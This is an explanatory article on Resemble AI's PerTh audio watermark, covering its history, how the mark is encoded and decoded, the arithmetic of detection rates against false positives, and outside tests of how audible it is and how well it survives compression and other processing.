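# PerTh: Resemble AI's audio watermark and what it can prove about a voice recording

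## What PerTh is and why Resemble AI built it

PerTh is a digital watermark for recorded speech, made by the company Resemble AI. It is a signal added to a recording that listeners should not notice but that matching software can find. One neural network, the encoder, adds the mark to a clip, and another, the decoder, later checks whether the mark is there. The name, short for "perceptual threshold", refers to how the encoder hides the mark in sounds too faint to hear beneath the surrounding speech. Resemble announced PerTh in 2023 as a way to tag the artificial voices that its own software produced. It later released the model as open source, and in June 2026 it released a rebuilt commercial version that also marks images, video and text.

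Resemble AI was founded in 2019. In *Why a former voice AI company went all in on deepfake detection*, its chief executive, Zohaib Ahmed (2026), says the company began because video game studios were shipping games faster than actors could record lines, and generated speech looked like the answer. Its main business became voice cloning, in which software learns a person's voice from recordings and then speaks any text in that voice. Its best-known work is probably the artificial Andy Warhol voice that reads from the artist's diaries in a Netflix documentary.

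### Why a consent recording was no longer enough

Voice cloning also lets a fraudster speak as someone else. Resemble AI wrote in its launch post, *Introducing Neural Speech AI Watermarker* (2023), that artificial voices were coming close to human quality and that easy tools, including its own, were removing the need for skill in forgery.

Resemble already required customers who wanted to clone a voice to record a consent clip in that voice, and its system blocked them if the clip did not match their other recordings. A determined customer could fake the clip, but Resemble argued that anyone able to do so must already have deepfake tools and presumably had little need for Resemble's. Still, by the time PerTh launched, the company considered the check a start but no longer enough. Because the check happens before any speech is generated, it cannot help someone who later receives a suspicious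 recording and wants to know what made it.

The problem has grown since. Siwei Lyu (2025), in *2026 will be the year you get fooled by a deepfake*, judged that voice cloning had crossed the "indistinguishable threshold". Resemble's own engineer Zihan Jin (2026), in *Chatterbox Multilingual v3*, wrote that people can no longer reliably pick out synthetic speech by ear in most languages. (The test results in Jin's post measure how accurately software could transcribe the speech, which is a different matter from whether listeners are fooled.)

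Resemble also had commercial reasons. According to Resemble AI's *AI Security* (2023), PerTh began as an internal tag for the company's own output, and Resemble turned it into a product when it saw businesses worrying about AI firms training on their material. Its example was the audiobook seller Audible, which would have no way to tell if someone scraped its catalogue to train a speech model. If Audible had watermarked the catalogue first, Resemble hoped to find the watermark in the new model's speech. In the launch post, Resemble also guessed that the law might one day require such tools, as EU law now does.

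In April 2024, the company proposed a further use in *Written Testimony of Zohaib Ahmed, CEO and Founder of Resemble AI*. Ahmed (2024) urged a US Senate subcommittee to have all election audio watermarked, including candidates' real speeches, with the mark as a "tamper-evident seal" that could be checked against a public database. This nearly reverses the original purpose of showing that Resemble's software generated a voice, because the mark on a candidate's speech would be evidence that the recording is genuine.

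### Three ways to find out where a voice came from

Suppose an accountant receives a voice message that uses a clone of the company director's voice to ask for an urgent payment. The accountant could check the message for a watermark or signed metadata, or run a deepfake detector on it.

The watermark helps if the fraudster used software that adds one. The accountant can then run the file through the PerTh decoder and find the mark. Because the mark is part of the sound, it stays in the recording when somebody forwards the message, and it can also survive conversion to another format. If the fraudster used a speech generator that adds no PerTh mark, the decoder won't find one, and the accountant still won't know whether the recording is fake.

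Signed metadata is a record attached to the file. The software that generated the speech records its own identity and when it made the clip, then signs the record cryptographically, so any later change to the record is detectable. The best-known format is the C2PA manifest, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. The accountant could learn much more from an intact manifest than a yes or no, but manifests are easy to lose. Resemble AI's *Multimodal, imperceptible watermarks for audio, image, video and text* states that every platform strips metadata on upload. Resemble sells the alternative, so the "every" deserves some caution.

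A deepfake detector is software that estimates from the sound itself how likely speech is to be synthetic. Its great advantage here is that it needs no cooperation from the fraudster or the maker of the fraudster's software. However, it can mistake real speech for synthetic speech, or synthetic speech for real. Resemble launched its own detector, Resemble Detect, in July 2023, and Ahmed told the senators that it was up to 98% accurate.

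Resemble sells both tools. In Resemble AI's *An invisible watermark for every voice we generate*, the company says it uses PerTh to check whether a recording came from Resemble and the detector to check whether it is synthetic at all. The company proposed the same pairing to the US standards agency NIST in Resemble AI's *RFI Related to NIST AI Executive order*, arguing that cloning had outpaced the protections against it. Watermarks and metadata can both provide provenance, meaning evidence of where a recording came from and what was done to it, but only if someone added them beforehand.

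### From the 2023 announcement to PerTh Multimodal

The evidence fits a PerTh launch on 31 January 2023. An older copy of the launch post bears that date, although Resemble's website now dates the post, titled *Neural Speech Watermarker* (2023), to 18 December 2023. The December date is too late, because the company was already announcing "significant updates" to PerTh by 16 June. The trade publication Voicebot covered the launch in an undated report, *Resemble AI Creates Synthetic Audio Watermark to Tag Deepfake Speech*, which refers to the Warhol documentary, released in 2022, as last year's, so the report dates from 2023.

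With the June 2023 update, Resemble offered to mark any audio, including speech from competitors' generators. It also claimed that a speech model trained on marked recordings would now produce marked speech.

Sources disagree on when Resemble open-sourced PerTh, but the evidence points to 2025. Voicebot reported that Zohaib Ahmed promised on Twitter at the launch that Resemble would open-source the model. Obaid Ahmed, Resemble's head of product, later wrote in *The Watermark Can't Be Optional Anymore. So We Made It the Default* (2026) that this happened in 2023. However, the licence in the public code repository (Resemble AI, 2025) carries a 2025 copyright, and AI CERTs' *Resemble AI Watermark Ups Media Security Stakes* dates the code's release on GitHub to 13 May 2025 and an installable package to ten days later. These days are less certain than the year because AI CERTs, which promotes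 professional certifications, is not a strong source.

The model Resemble released was also more limited than the one it had announced. The launch post described packets of data hidden in speech. The open model (Resemble's V1, hereafter "open PerTh") writes only an implicit mark, which can be present or absent but carries no message. The software has an input for a custom message, but according to Resemble AI's documentation, the open model ignores it.

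Open PerTh reached most of its users through Chatterbox, Resemble's open text-to-speech model, which can clone a voice from a short sample. Resemble created the public repository on 23 April 2025, and by early June it had almost 6,000 stars, which are GitHub's bookmarks. According to Resemble AI's *Chatterbox TTS* (2025), Chatterbox automatically adds a PerTh mark to every audio file it generates, and anyone can check a file with a few lines of code that return 0.0 if there is no watermark and 1.0 if there is one. Jin said that adding the mark during speech generation creates so little overhead that Resemble saw no reason to leave it out.

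However, the licence allows anyone to modify Chatterbox, including by removing the default marking step. Not every official way of running Chatterbox adds the watermark by default, either. When Resemble released the 25-language version in June 2026, people who ran it through NVIDIA's ready-made server package had to ask Resemble for a key before they could add watermarks. Jin also noted that the mark, when present, shows only that Chatterbox made the audio, not which version or customer produced it.

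Two weeks later, on 24 June 2026, Resemble launched PerTh Multimodal. In *PerTh Multimodal*, John Meade (2026), the company's director of machine learning, said the company had rebuilt its watermark from the ground up because some common kinds of audio processing, such as pitch shifting, weakened the V1 mark, and because an audio-only tool covered too little of what the coming EU rules would require. The new version adds explicit marks, which carry a string of bits the customer chooses. These marks can hold 16 bits in audio and up to 256 in images and video, according to Resemble AI's *A multimodal watermark for every piece of content you generate*. Text can carry only an implicit mark. Open PerTh remains free to use, while PerTh Multimodal is a paid service for businesses.

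In August 2026, Resemble stopped selling voice cloning and text-to-speech, the services whose output PerTh was meant to identify. It keeps Chatterbox online as an archive without support or updates. Resemble now describes itself as a detection company. Sugue (2026) reported in *Resemble AI launches tool to spot agents on websites* that the company's November release sorts website visitors into people, AI agents and bots. Resemble still sells PerTh, mainly as a way for other companies to mark their own material.

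### What Resemble claimed at launch

The 2023 post made four main claims for PerTh:

- Listeners cannot hear the mark.
- The mark is difficult to remove, because the encoder ties it closely to the speech and places it in the frequencies most common in speech.
- The decoder achieves a "nearly 100% data recovery rate" after edits such as resampling and re-encoding, and it can work from any part of a clip that is not silent.
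- The mark identifies the source of a clip and shows whether anyone has tampered with it.

### Missed marks and false alarms

A decoder can miss a watermark that is there or report one that isn't. The detection rate is the share of marked clips it recognises, and the false positive rate is the share of unmarked clips it wrongly flags. A detection rate means very little by itself, because a program that labelled every file "watermarked" would have a detection rate of 100%.

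The two rates both depend on the same threshold. With the 16-bit explicit mark, the decoder reads 16 bits from a clip, possibly with errors, and the user decides how many must match the expected message for the clip to count as marked. Meade published both rates for three thresholds. The last column below gives an example in which a phone company screens a million voice messages, 1,000 of which carry the mark.

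| Bits that must match | Detection rate | False positive rate | Share of flagged messages that really carry the mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 of 16 | 99.9% | about 1% | about 9% |
| 14 of 16 | 98.9% | about 0.2% | about 33% |
| 15 of 16 | 91.8% | about 0.03% | about 75% |

At 13 bits, Meade's recommended default, the phone company finds 999 of its 1,000 marked messages but also flags roughly 10,000 of the 999,000 unmarked ones. About ten in every eleven alarms are false because the 1% false positive rate applies to so many unmarked messages. For legal evidence, Meade advises 14 bits.

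The rates in both columns appear to be calculated rather than measured on recordings, because simple arithmetic reproduces them. Of the 65,536 possible strings of 16 bits, 697 agree with any given message in at least 13 places, which is 1.06%. That is the false positive rate if an unmarked clip yields random bits, though real speech might not. The detection rates follow from assuming that the decoder reads each bit correctly 97% of the time, independently of the others, and 97% is about what Meade reports for ideal conditions. Meade also warns that accuracy per bit may fall below 80% under some conditions. At exactly 80%, the same arithmetic gives a detection rate of about 60% for the 13-bit threshold.

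The same trade-off applies to an implicit mark, although it has no 16 bits to count. The open PerTh decoder computes a score and by default rounds it to 0 or 1, so the user doesn't see how close the score was to the cutoff. Resemble AI's example robustness test, supplied with the code, counts a mark as having survived if the score exceeds 0.75, a threshold described as arbitrary in a comment beside it.

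Resemble AI's headline accuracy figures for open PerTh don't include a false positive rate, the share of unmarked clips that the decoder wrongly flags. The company gives "99.9% decode accuracy" on its product page and claims "nearly 100% detection accuracy" in the Chatterbox documentation. The usual remedy is to set the false positive rate first and then measure the detection rate. For example, the detection rate at 1% false positives is the share of marked clips that a decoder recognises when its threshold is set so that it wrongly flags 1 in 100 unmarked clips.

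## How PerTh hides a mark in speech and reads it back

PerTh relies on two facts about hearing. The ear is more sensitive to some frequencies than to others, so a very low tone has to be much stronger than a tone in the middle of the speech range before anyone notices it. A loud sound also hides quieter sounds close to it in frequency and time, an effect called auditory masking. While a speaker holds a vowel with a lot of energy around 500 Hz (vibrations per second), a listener will probably miss a faint tone at 550 Hz but might notice the same tone at 3,000 Hz, because nothing loud is near it.

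In its launch post, Resemble AI compares masking to a "blanket" that a loud sound lays over nearby sounds. How far the masking extends depends on the loud sound's frequency, so no single volume will hide a mark everywhere. The encoder has to adjust what it adds as the speech changes from moment to moment.

### From waveform to marked waveform

Anyone can check how open PerTh works, because Resemble AI published its code. Suppose someone runs it on a ten-second clip of generated speech:

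1. The software converts the clip to 32,000 samples per second. (A sample is one measurement of the sound wave.)
2. It computes a spectrogram, a table of how much energy the sound has at each frequency in each short slice of time. The slices are 64 milliseconds long and a new one starts every 10 milliseconds, so they overlap, and ten seconds of speech gives about 1,000 columns. The 1,025 rows run from 0 to 16,000 Hz. Each cell has a magnitude, which is the strength of the sound there, and a phase, which is the position of the wave in its cycle.
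3. It converts the magnitudes to decibels and rescales them so that −180 decibels becomes 0 and +15 decibels becomes 1.
4. The encoder takes the lowest 128 rows, which reach up to about 2,000 Hz, and computes a small number to add to each cell. The other 897 rows stay as they were.
5. The software combines the new magnitudes with the original phases, turns the result back into a waveform and restores the original sample rate.

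Step 4 is the watermark itself. As a formula:

*M′*(*f*, *t*) = *M*(*f*, *t*) + *g*(*t*) × *R*(*f*, *t*)

Here *f* is the row (frequency) and *t* is the column (time slice). *M* is the rescaled level of a cell before marking, and *M′* is its level afterwards. *R* is the number the encoder computes. It can be positive or negative, and it is always 0 in the upper 897 rows. The switch *g* is 0 for near-silent slices and 1 for all others.

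Because *M* is on a decibel scale, adding to it multiplies the underlying magnitude by 10 to the power 9.75 × *g* × *R*. If *R* is 0.005, the level rises by about 1 decibel and the magnitude by about 12%. The same *R* therefore changes a loud cell much more than a quiet one in absolute terms, which keeps the mark roughly in proportion to the speech around it.

The switch skips a slice if its total level is under 5% of the loudest slice's. Because the scale starts at −180 decibels, only near-digital silence falls below that threshold. A pause with ordinary room noise still gets a mark.

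The encoder's only input is the spectrogram, with no message or secret key, and everyone who downloads the model gets the same network. The encoder computes what to add to each slice from that slice and the 15 on each side, about a third of a second of speech, so different speech gets a different pattern.

The released code doesn't calculate what a listener could hear in each new clip. Its settings include a "psychoacoustic" penalty that applied during training, but the release doesn't include the formula. Masking therefore influenced what the encoder learned. Resemble AI's product page says of the newer version that "Nothing is added that falls outside the perceptual threshold". If that version works the same way, the claim is better read as a design goal than as a guarantee.

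Outside testing also shows the low-frequency placement. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) subtracted original clips from marked ones for four open audio watermarks and found that open PerTh's addition was the strongest of the four at low frequencies.

### Why the mark stays in the low rows of a spectrogram

Meade describes PerTh Multimodal the same way, as adding to the low-frequency magnitudes of a spectrogram. The 2,000 Hz limit and the other figures above are documented only for open PerTh.

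One of Meade's reasons for this design is speed. A network that writes a waveform directly has to produce every sample, which at open PerTh's rate would be 32,000 numbers per second of audio. The encoder produces 12,800 (128 rows for each of 100 slices). Open PerTh was the fastest watermark Kazempourradi and colleagues tested, taking 1.59 milliseconds of computing per second of audio. The next fastest, Meta's open watermark AudioSeal, took 4.90.

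Meade also says that leaving the high rows alone guarantees "perfect reconstruction of high-frequency content". In open PerTh this holds only up to 16,000 Hz, because converting a recording to 32,000 samples per second discards higher frequencies. Speech has little energy at those frequencies, so the loss would matter more for music.

The remaining reason is resistance to removal. Much of what makes speech intelligible lies below 2,000 Hz, so an attacker can't simply filter out that band and keep a usable recording. This argument is weaker against someone who makes small changes within the band, since such changes can leave speech intact, as the encoder's own changes do.

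### How the decoder reaches its score

To check a clip, open PerTh repeats steps 1 to 3 and passes the lowest 128 rows to the decoder. It doesn't need the original recording. The decoder processes three versions of the spectrogram, at 75%, 100% and 125% of its original length. Presumably this helps it find a mark in speech that someone has sped up or slowed down.

For each version, the decoder gives every slice a watermark score and a weight. It averages each across all slices that aren't near-silent, then combines the three versions' average scores, giving more influence to versions with higher average weights. The software limits the result to between 0 and 1 and, by default, rounds it to 0 or 1 with a cutoff of 0.5.

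The user gets one score for the whole clip, which doesn't show where the mark is. If somebody inserts one marked sentence into a long genuine recording, the unmarked slices could pull the average below 0.5. Resemble says any segment that isn't silent is enough to find the mark, so a user can check for a splice by cutting the recording into pieces and testing each one.

### Training the two networks against distortion

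Resemble trained the encoder and decoder together. In each round, the encoder marks some clips, and the decoder scores the marked and unmarked versions. Training then adjusts the networks so that marked clips score closer to 1 and unmarked clips closer to 0, while the penalty discourages audible changes.

With only clean audio, the encoder might settle on a pattern that the first file conversion would destroy. Resemble therefore distorts the audio before it reaches the decoder. The function for this in open PerTh's code has four distortions, each of which it applies at random:

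- It adds noise to the spectrogram (one time in eight).
- It converts the spectrogram to a waveform and back (one time in four).
- It shifts the audio by 10 to 120 milliseconds (one time in eight).
- It stretches or squeezes the audio by up to 10% (one time in eight).

Combining the new magnitudes with the old phases leaves neighbouring slices slightly mismatched where they overlap. Converting to a waveform and back smooths out the mismatch, so the decoder never receives exactly the mark that the encoder wrote.

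These conditions are mild. The four draws are independent, so about half the time the function applies no distortion. It includes no MP3 compression, although Resemble AI's page on the original PerTh lists re-encoding among the changes that training simulated. It also lacks pitch shifting and low-pass filtering, which Resemble later admitted were among V1's weaknesses. Another time-stretching method is switched off, with a comment about "numerical instability". Resemble may have trained the released model with more distortions than the published function contains.

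Some distortions can't be used between the two networks during training. Training relies on gradients, which estimate how a small change to each number in a network would change the final error. Gradients are computed backwards from the decoder's output, so the decoder can learn from any distorted audio, but the encoder learns only if the gradients can pass back through the distortion. Rounding blocks them. If a distortion rounds both 0.37 and 0.371 to 0.4, a small change by the encoder appears to have no effect, so the encoder can't learn from it.

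Meade says PerTh Multimodal uses distortions that give usable gradients or, where that isn't possible, a workaround called straight-through estimation. With this workaround, the software rounds the numbers in the forward pass but calculates the gradient as if it hadn't. The resulting gradient is inexact but often points in a useful direction. These methods let Resemble train against coarser number formats, telephone-style compression, reverb, noise and missing frequency bands.

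Two further changes to training are documented only for PerTh Multimodal. Resemble periodically tests the model on audio outside the training set, measures its accuracy for each kind of distortion, and then uses the kinds with poor accuracy more often. This reduces unnecessary training on distortions the model already handles well, but it doesn't add any distortions that Resemble left out. Resemble also increases the number of clips per adjustment as training goes on, which makes the later adjustments steadier.

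### A mark that says "present" and a mark that carries a message

The trained weights confirm that open PerTh writes only implicit marks. SceneWorks' *perth-implicit* is a third-party copy of the weights. It contains 56 arrays of numbers, exactly those required for one encoder and one decoder of this design, leaving none for a second model.

To read an explicit mark, the decoder has to recover each of the 16 bits in the customer's message. This is harder than reading an implicit mark because the same speech has to provide evidence for 16 yes-or-no answers instead of one. According to Meade, the implicit model in PerTh Multimodal works on audio as short as half a second, while the explicit model needs up to two seconds for high accuracy and is much less robust to distortion.

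On its product page, Resemble AI suggests encoding an organisation's name in the mark, but 16 bits can hold only two letters in the usual text encoding. In practice the mark would hold a number between 0 and 65,535, and somebody would have to keep a list of which number belongs to whom.

Customers can't get even that through the public programming interface. Resemble AI's *Apply Watermark* documentation describes a custom message setting for images and video but says it is "ignored for audio". For audio files, Resemble AI's *Detect Watermark* describes a verdict of present, absent or inconclusive, with a confidence score for each version of PerTh. The service runs the V1 and PerTh Multimodal decoders side by side and reports "present" if either finds a mark, so a false alarm from either one produces a wrong answer. When PerTh Multimodal launched, Resemble was still looking for partners to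 evaluate explicit marks in real use.

### What matching 13 of 16 bits is worth

The arithmetic behind Meade's thresholds is the binomial formula, which gives the chance of a certain number of successes in a series of independent tries. If the decoder reads each bit correctly with probability *p*, the chance that at least *k* of the 16 bits match the expected message is

*P*(*k*) = Σ C(16, *i*) × *p*^*i* × (1 − *p*)^(16 − *i*), summed over *i* from *k* to 16,

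where *i* is the number of matching bits and C(16, *i*) is the number of ways to choose which *i* bits they are. For a marked clip under ideal conditions, *p* is about 0.97. For an unmarked clip whose decoded bits are random, *p* is 0.5.

| Bits that must match | Marks found at 97% per bit | Marks found at 80% per bit | Random strings that pass | False alarms per million unmarked clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
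| 13 | 99.9% | 59.8% | 1.06% | 10,600 |
| 14 | 98.9% | 35.2% | 0.21% | 2,100 |
| 15 | 91.8% | 14.1% | 0.03% | 260 |
| 16 | 61.4% | 2.8% | 0.0015% | 15 |

If accuracy dropped to 80% per bit, the phone company from the earlier example would find only about 600 of its 1,000 marked messages at the 13-bit threshold and would still get more than 10,000 false alarms. Requiring 15 matching bits would cut the false alarms to about 260, but the company would find only about 140 of the marked messages.

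Even a perfect match is weak evidence by the standards of large services. Kazempourradi and colleagues wanted at most one false match per million checks against a given message. A 16-bit mark can't meet that limit at any threshold, because a random string matches all 16 bits about 15 times in a million.

The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, which may not be true of real audio. Suppose the decoder reads 90% of marked clips perfectly, and the other 10% come from noisy calls where it gets only 70% of the bits right. Average accuracy is still 97%, but with the 13-bit threshold the decoder now detects about 92% of the marks instead of 99.9%.

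Unmarked clips have the same problem. When Kazempourradi and colleagues ran open PerTh's decoder on unmarked audio, it wrongly reported a mark in 18 of 414 checks. All 18 came from two of the 46 source clips, each of which failed all nine of its checks across different sample rates and types of processing. They tested the implicit model, so the rate doesn't carry over to the explicit one. But the result suggests that some voices or recordings will trigger false alarms repeatedly, and we can't predict which ones from a formula for random bits.

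False matches are more likely when the user doesn't know which message to expect. A company that wants to learn which of its customers made a clip has to compare the decoded bits with every customer's message, and each comparison is another chance of a false match. With 100 customers and randomly chosen messages, about two-thirds of unmarked clips would match at least one customer at the 13-bit threshold. Meade's default is therefore reasonable for checking whether a clip carries the company's mark, but too loose for identifying which customer made it.

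### Why the payload can't hold an ordinary digital signature

A digital signature seems a natural thing to put in a watermark. The signer uses a private key to compute a string of bits from a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signer produced it. The check is designed to fail if even one bit of the signature is wrong.

Traditional digital signatures are a poor fit for a decoder that makes mistakes, and Meade says they are "not compatible with probabilistic decoding". They are also too large for PerTh, since a signature in the common Ed25519 scheme takes 512 bits and the audio payload has 16. Even if PerTh had room for all 512 bits, at 97% accuracy per bit the whole signature would come through intact about once in six million clips.

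Error correction can help, but it adds to the payload. *Asymmetric Phase Coding Audio Watermarking* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) fits a full Ed25519 signature into speech without a neural network. Its payload is 145 bytes, or 1,160 bits, including a 49-byte message and 30 bytes for repairing errors. In tests on 1,905 ten-second clips under eight conditions, including MP3 compression and cropping, the signature checked out in at least 98.3% of clips under each condition. No unsigned clip passed, and no clip passed under the wrong key.

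A watermark can carry a signature, but PerTh's decoder is too inaccurate for the method of Yang and colleagues. The repair bytes can fix up to 15 damaged bytes, but at 97% accuracy per bit, with independent errors, about 31 of the 145 bytes would contain a mistake. The method also needs at least four seconds of audio and reduces sound quality somewhat. It scored 3.82 on PESQ, an automatic measure of speech quality, while Yang and colleagues cite about 4.47 for AudioSeal.

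Without a signature, the 16 bits are a number that anyone with the decoder can read, which is why Meade calls payloads "effectively public information". A customer could scramble the number to hide its meaning, but strangers could still recognise it on other clips and, with access to the encoder, write it into their own recordings. PerTh's security therefore depends on the mark being hard to remove, and customers shouldn't put anything secret in it. For customers who need strong proof of ownership, Meade recommends a custom model for each user. The trained networks would then act as a secret key, but only while the customer controls who can use them.

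## Can people hear the mark, and does it survive editing?

A stronger watermark can survive more processing, but people are more likely to hear it. Chernin and Fetaya (2026) measured this trade-off in *CRAW* using an older watermark called Timbre, which, much like PerTh, changes the magnitudes in a spectrogram and keeps the original phases. After they passed marked clips through EnCodec, a neural codec (a compression system that rebuilds sound from a learned compact code), the Timbre decoder found only about 4% of the marks. When they retrained Timbre against a wider range of distortions, including a different neural codec, the decoder found nearly all of them. But Timbre's score on PESQ, the automatic measure of speech quality, fell from 4.02 to 3.06 on a scale that ends at about 4.6.

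Chernin and Fetaya then recovered most of the lost quality, partly by leaving the mark out of the tenth of the spectrogram where it did the most damage. PESQ rose to 4.00, and the decoder still found about 97% of the marks after EnCodec. So a tougher mark doesn't have to sound much worse, as long as the encoder puts it in the right places.

### How strong PerTh's mark is

Resemble AI's page on the model-hosting site Replicate, *resemble-ai/watermark*, states that "audio quality remains unchanged" but gives no measurements. Outside researchers have measured the watermark's effect on audio quality.

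*Multiplexing Neural Audio Watermarks* (2025) compared open PerTh with Meta's AudioSeal on 2,620 clips from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings. PerTh scored 4.34 on PESQ and AudioSeal scored 4.50. Both scores are above 4, which Chernin and Fetaya describe as nearly transparent.

The two marks differed much more in strength. The speech was 15.7 decibels stronger than PerTh's mark and 28.0 decibels stronger than AudioSeal's. PerTh's mark had about 16% of the amplitude of the speech, and AudioSeal's had about 4%. That 12.3-decibel gap means PerTh's mark had about four times the amplitude of AudioSeal's.

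Two later studies also found that PerTh's mark is strong. Kazempourradi and colleagues got almost the same ratio for PerTh, 15.5 decibels. *Black-box Audio Watermark Removal via Diffusion Priors* (Yao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared five watermarks and found that PerTh changed the signal roughly 4 to 10 times as much as the others.

### Why a stronger mark can still be hard to hear

A mark with four times the amplitude isn't necessarily four times as noticeable. In the tests by Kazempourradi and colleagues, the open watermark WavMark was 36.3 decibels weaker than the speech, so PerTh's change was about 11 times larger than WavMark's. Yet PerTh scored better on PESQ for speech, 4.38 against 4.15.

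The likely reason is where each encoder puts its mark. The decibel ratio counts audible and inaudible differences between the two clips equally. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Vulnerability of Neural Audio Watermarks Under Speech Enhancement*, found that PerTh's additions cluster near the loudest parts of the spectrogram, where masking hides the most. Yao and colleagues report that WavMark's distortions are in quiet regions, where there is less sound to cover them.

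PerTh also makes existing parts of the speech slightly louder or quieter, which is less noticeable than adding a new sound. If the 16% figure came entirely from these changes, a typical change would be about 1.5 decibels. People start to notice a change in a steady sound at very roughly 1 decibel, and a brief change within busy speech is harder to notice. So PerTh's mark may well be close to the limit of what people can hear, and audible in some parts of a clip.

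PESQ can't settle whether people can hear the mark, because it only predicts how they would rate a clip. It was designed for telephone speech, so its scores are of little use for music. Its standards body withdrew it in January 2024 in favour of a successor, but researchers still use it to compare results.

### What the listening test measured

Yao and colleagues also asked people. Sixteen listeners rated clips from 0 to 100, with five source clips for each type of sound. These are the scores for marked clips before any further processing:

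| Watermark | Speech | Music | Environmental sounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| PerTh | 92.3 | 92.6 | 90.7 |
| AudioSeal | 95.3 | 95.6 | 92.0 |
| Timbre | 95.6 | 95.0 | 93.6 |
| SilentCipher | 96.7 | 93.3 | 94.9 |
| WavMark | 98.4 | 92.8 | 94.1 |

PerTh came last in all three columns, but these scores probably don't show whether people can hear the mark. Yao and colleagues wanted to measure the damage done by later processing, so they used the watermarked clip as the reference and gave listeners no unmarked original to compare it with. The scores in the table therefore seem to come from comparing marked clips with themselves, in which case a perfect listener would have given every one of them 100.

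The missing points could come from ordinary inconsistency between listeners, or PerTh's clips could have sounded slightly worse in a way people noticed even without the original. PerTh consistently came last, which weakly suggests the second explanation. But it trailed WavMark by only about 0.1 points on music, and with so few clips, even the 3-point gap to AudioSeal on speech could be due to chance.

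None of these studies played people the original and marked versions in random order and asked which was which, as a proper test would. On the current evidence, PerTh's mark is probably hard to notice in ordinary speech, but Resemble's stronger claim, that nobody can hear it, is untested.

### Which kinds of processing the mark survives

Three outside studies measured how often open PerTh's decoder still finds the mark after processing. All three used speech from LibriSpeech.

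| | *Multiplexing Neural Audio Watermarks* | Yao and colleagues | Zhong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech clips | 2,620 | 100 | 200 |
| False positive rate | 1% or 5% (see below) | 1% | 1% |
| MP3 | 100% | 100% | – |
| Opus (common in internet calls) | 100% | – | – |
| Slight time-stretching | – | 100% | – |
| Low-pass filter (keeps sound below 4,000 Hz) | – | 100% | – |
| High-pass filter (keeps sound above 500 Hz) | – | 100% | – |
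| Blanking out some frequencies | 98% | – | – |
| Echo | 86% | – | – |
| Simulated room acoustics | 84% | – | – |
| Added noise | 100% | under 1% | 86.5% |
| Pitch shift | – | under 1% | – |
| EnCodec | 96% | 50% | 60% |
| Speech tokeniser | 14% | – | – |

The decoder almost always finds the mark after common changes to a voice message, such as saving it as an MP3, sending it over an internet call or playing it slightly faster. Noise reduction seems mostly harmless too. Zhong and colleagues ran two conventional noise-reduction models on speech carrying six different watermarks, and the decoders still found at least 98% of the marks on average.

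Room acoustics are more of a problem. If a fraudster plays a cloned voice through a loudspeaker into a phone, the recording includes the room's reflections. About one mark in six did not survive simulated reflections, and a real loudspeaker and microphone would add further distortion.

The noise results range from 100% to under 1%, at least partly because the studies added different amounts of noise. The 86.5% result is for speech 20 decibels stronger than the noise. Zhong and colleagues found that heavier noise almost erased PerTh's mark, but it also left the speech hardly usable, with an average score of about 1.5 out of 5 on an automatic quality measure. In Yao and colleagues' study, listeners rated the noisy clips at about 26 out of 100. *Multiplexing Neural Audio Watermarks* doesn't give the noise level behind its 100% result.

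Speech tokenisers damage the mark more than any other compression method in the table. A tokeniser turns speech into a sequence of discrete codes, which a language model can process like words, and a second network rebuilds the sound from them. The codes keep what was said and roughly how it sounded, but not small changes in level, so most of the mark is lost. AudioSeal's detection rate was even lower, at 0%.

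Yao et al. and Zhong et al. also found that regenerating speech with a generative model can reduce PerTh's detection rate to near zero.

### Is PerTh tougher than AudioSeal?

Across the 11 kinds of processing in *Multiplexing Neural Audio Watermarks*, PerTh's detection rate averaged 89% and AudioSeal's averaged 83%. PerTh's higher rate is expected from the trade-off, because its mark is about four times as strong as AudioSeal's.

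I would not read much into the size of the lead, though, since MP3 alone accounts for about half of it.

In that study, AudioSeal's detection rate after MP3 compression was 66%, but Yao and colleagues measured 100%. AudioSeal was also ahead after echo (94% against 86%) and EnCodec (99% against 96%). Which watermark looks tougher depends heavily on the kinds of processing researchers test.

### Why the EnCodec results differ

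PerTh's detection rate after EnCodec was 96% in one study and 50% and 60% in two others. The two lower rates came from tests of 100 and 200 clips, so the gap between them could easily be chance, but chance doesn't explain the 96%.

Gentler compression can't explain the better result in *Multiplexing Neural Audio Watermarks*. The paper doesn't give its EnCodec bitrate, but the Yao and Zhong studies both used 24 kilobits per second, which is EnCodec's highest and therefore gentlest standard setting.

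The threshold is a more likely cause. The text of *Multiplexing Neural Audio Watermarks* gives a false positive rate of 1%, but its results tables are labeled 0.05, which suggests 5%. The numbers fit 5% better. For one combination of PerTh and AudioSeal, the study reports a 100% detection rate after EnCodec and an AUC of 0.95. (AUC is the chance that a random marked clip scores higher than a random unmarked one.) If a decoder finds every marked clip and wrongly flags only 1% of unmarked ones, its AUC must be about 0.99 or more.

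Zhong and colleagues were stricter and never let PerTh's threshold drop below 0.5, even if a lower one would have kept false positives under 1%. For someone who needs few false alarms, 50% to 60% is the safer estimate.

Stronger compression would probably damage PerTh's mark more. AudioSeal's mark survived EnCodec at 24 kilobits per second every time in both smaller studies, but at 6 kilobits Chernin and Fetaya got a result equivalent to finding about 8% of the marks. Part of that drop may come from their scoring AudioSeal on its message bits instead of its separate presence score. None of these studies reports a result for PerTh at 6 kilobits.

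Whether the mark survives also depends on the type of sound. In tests by Yao and colleagues, PerTh's mark survived EnCodec in 89% of music clips and 90% of environmental recordings, but only 50% of speech clips. Results on speech therefore don't apply to other audio, or vice versa.

### Resemble's 2023 claim and its 2026 admission

At launch, Resemble claimed nearly 100% data recovery after edits such as resampling and re-encoding. The outside results for MP3 and Opus support the weaker claim that the decoder can still detect the mark. They don't test data recovery, because open PerTh carries no data to recover.

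In June 2026, Meade listed four kinds of processing that "consistently degraded watermark recovery" in V1: shifting the pitch, applying a low-pass filter, adding noise and removing a continuous band of frequencies. Meade added that none of them is unusual. Pitch shifting is standard in audio production, and many encoders apply a low-pass filter by default.

The outside tests confirm that the mark is vulnerable to pitch shifting and to enough noise. Open PerTh's mark lies below about 2,000 Hz, so a low-pass filter that keeps everything below 4,000 Hz barely touches it, and the mark's survival in that test may not contradict Resemble. Meade doesn't say which filters caused trouble, but they presumably had a lower cutoff, which would also make the speech sound muffled. The closest outside test of missing bands blanked out some frequencies, and 98% of marks survived. That test may not have removed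 a continuous band, so it doesn't show that Resemble was wrong.

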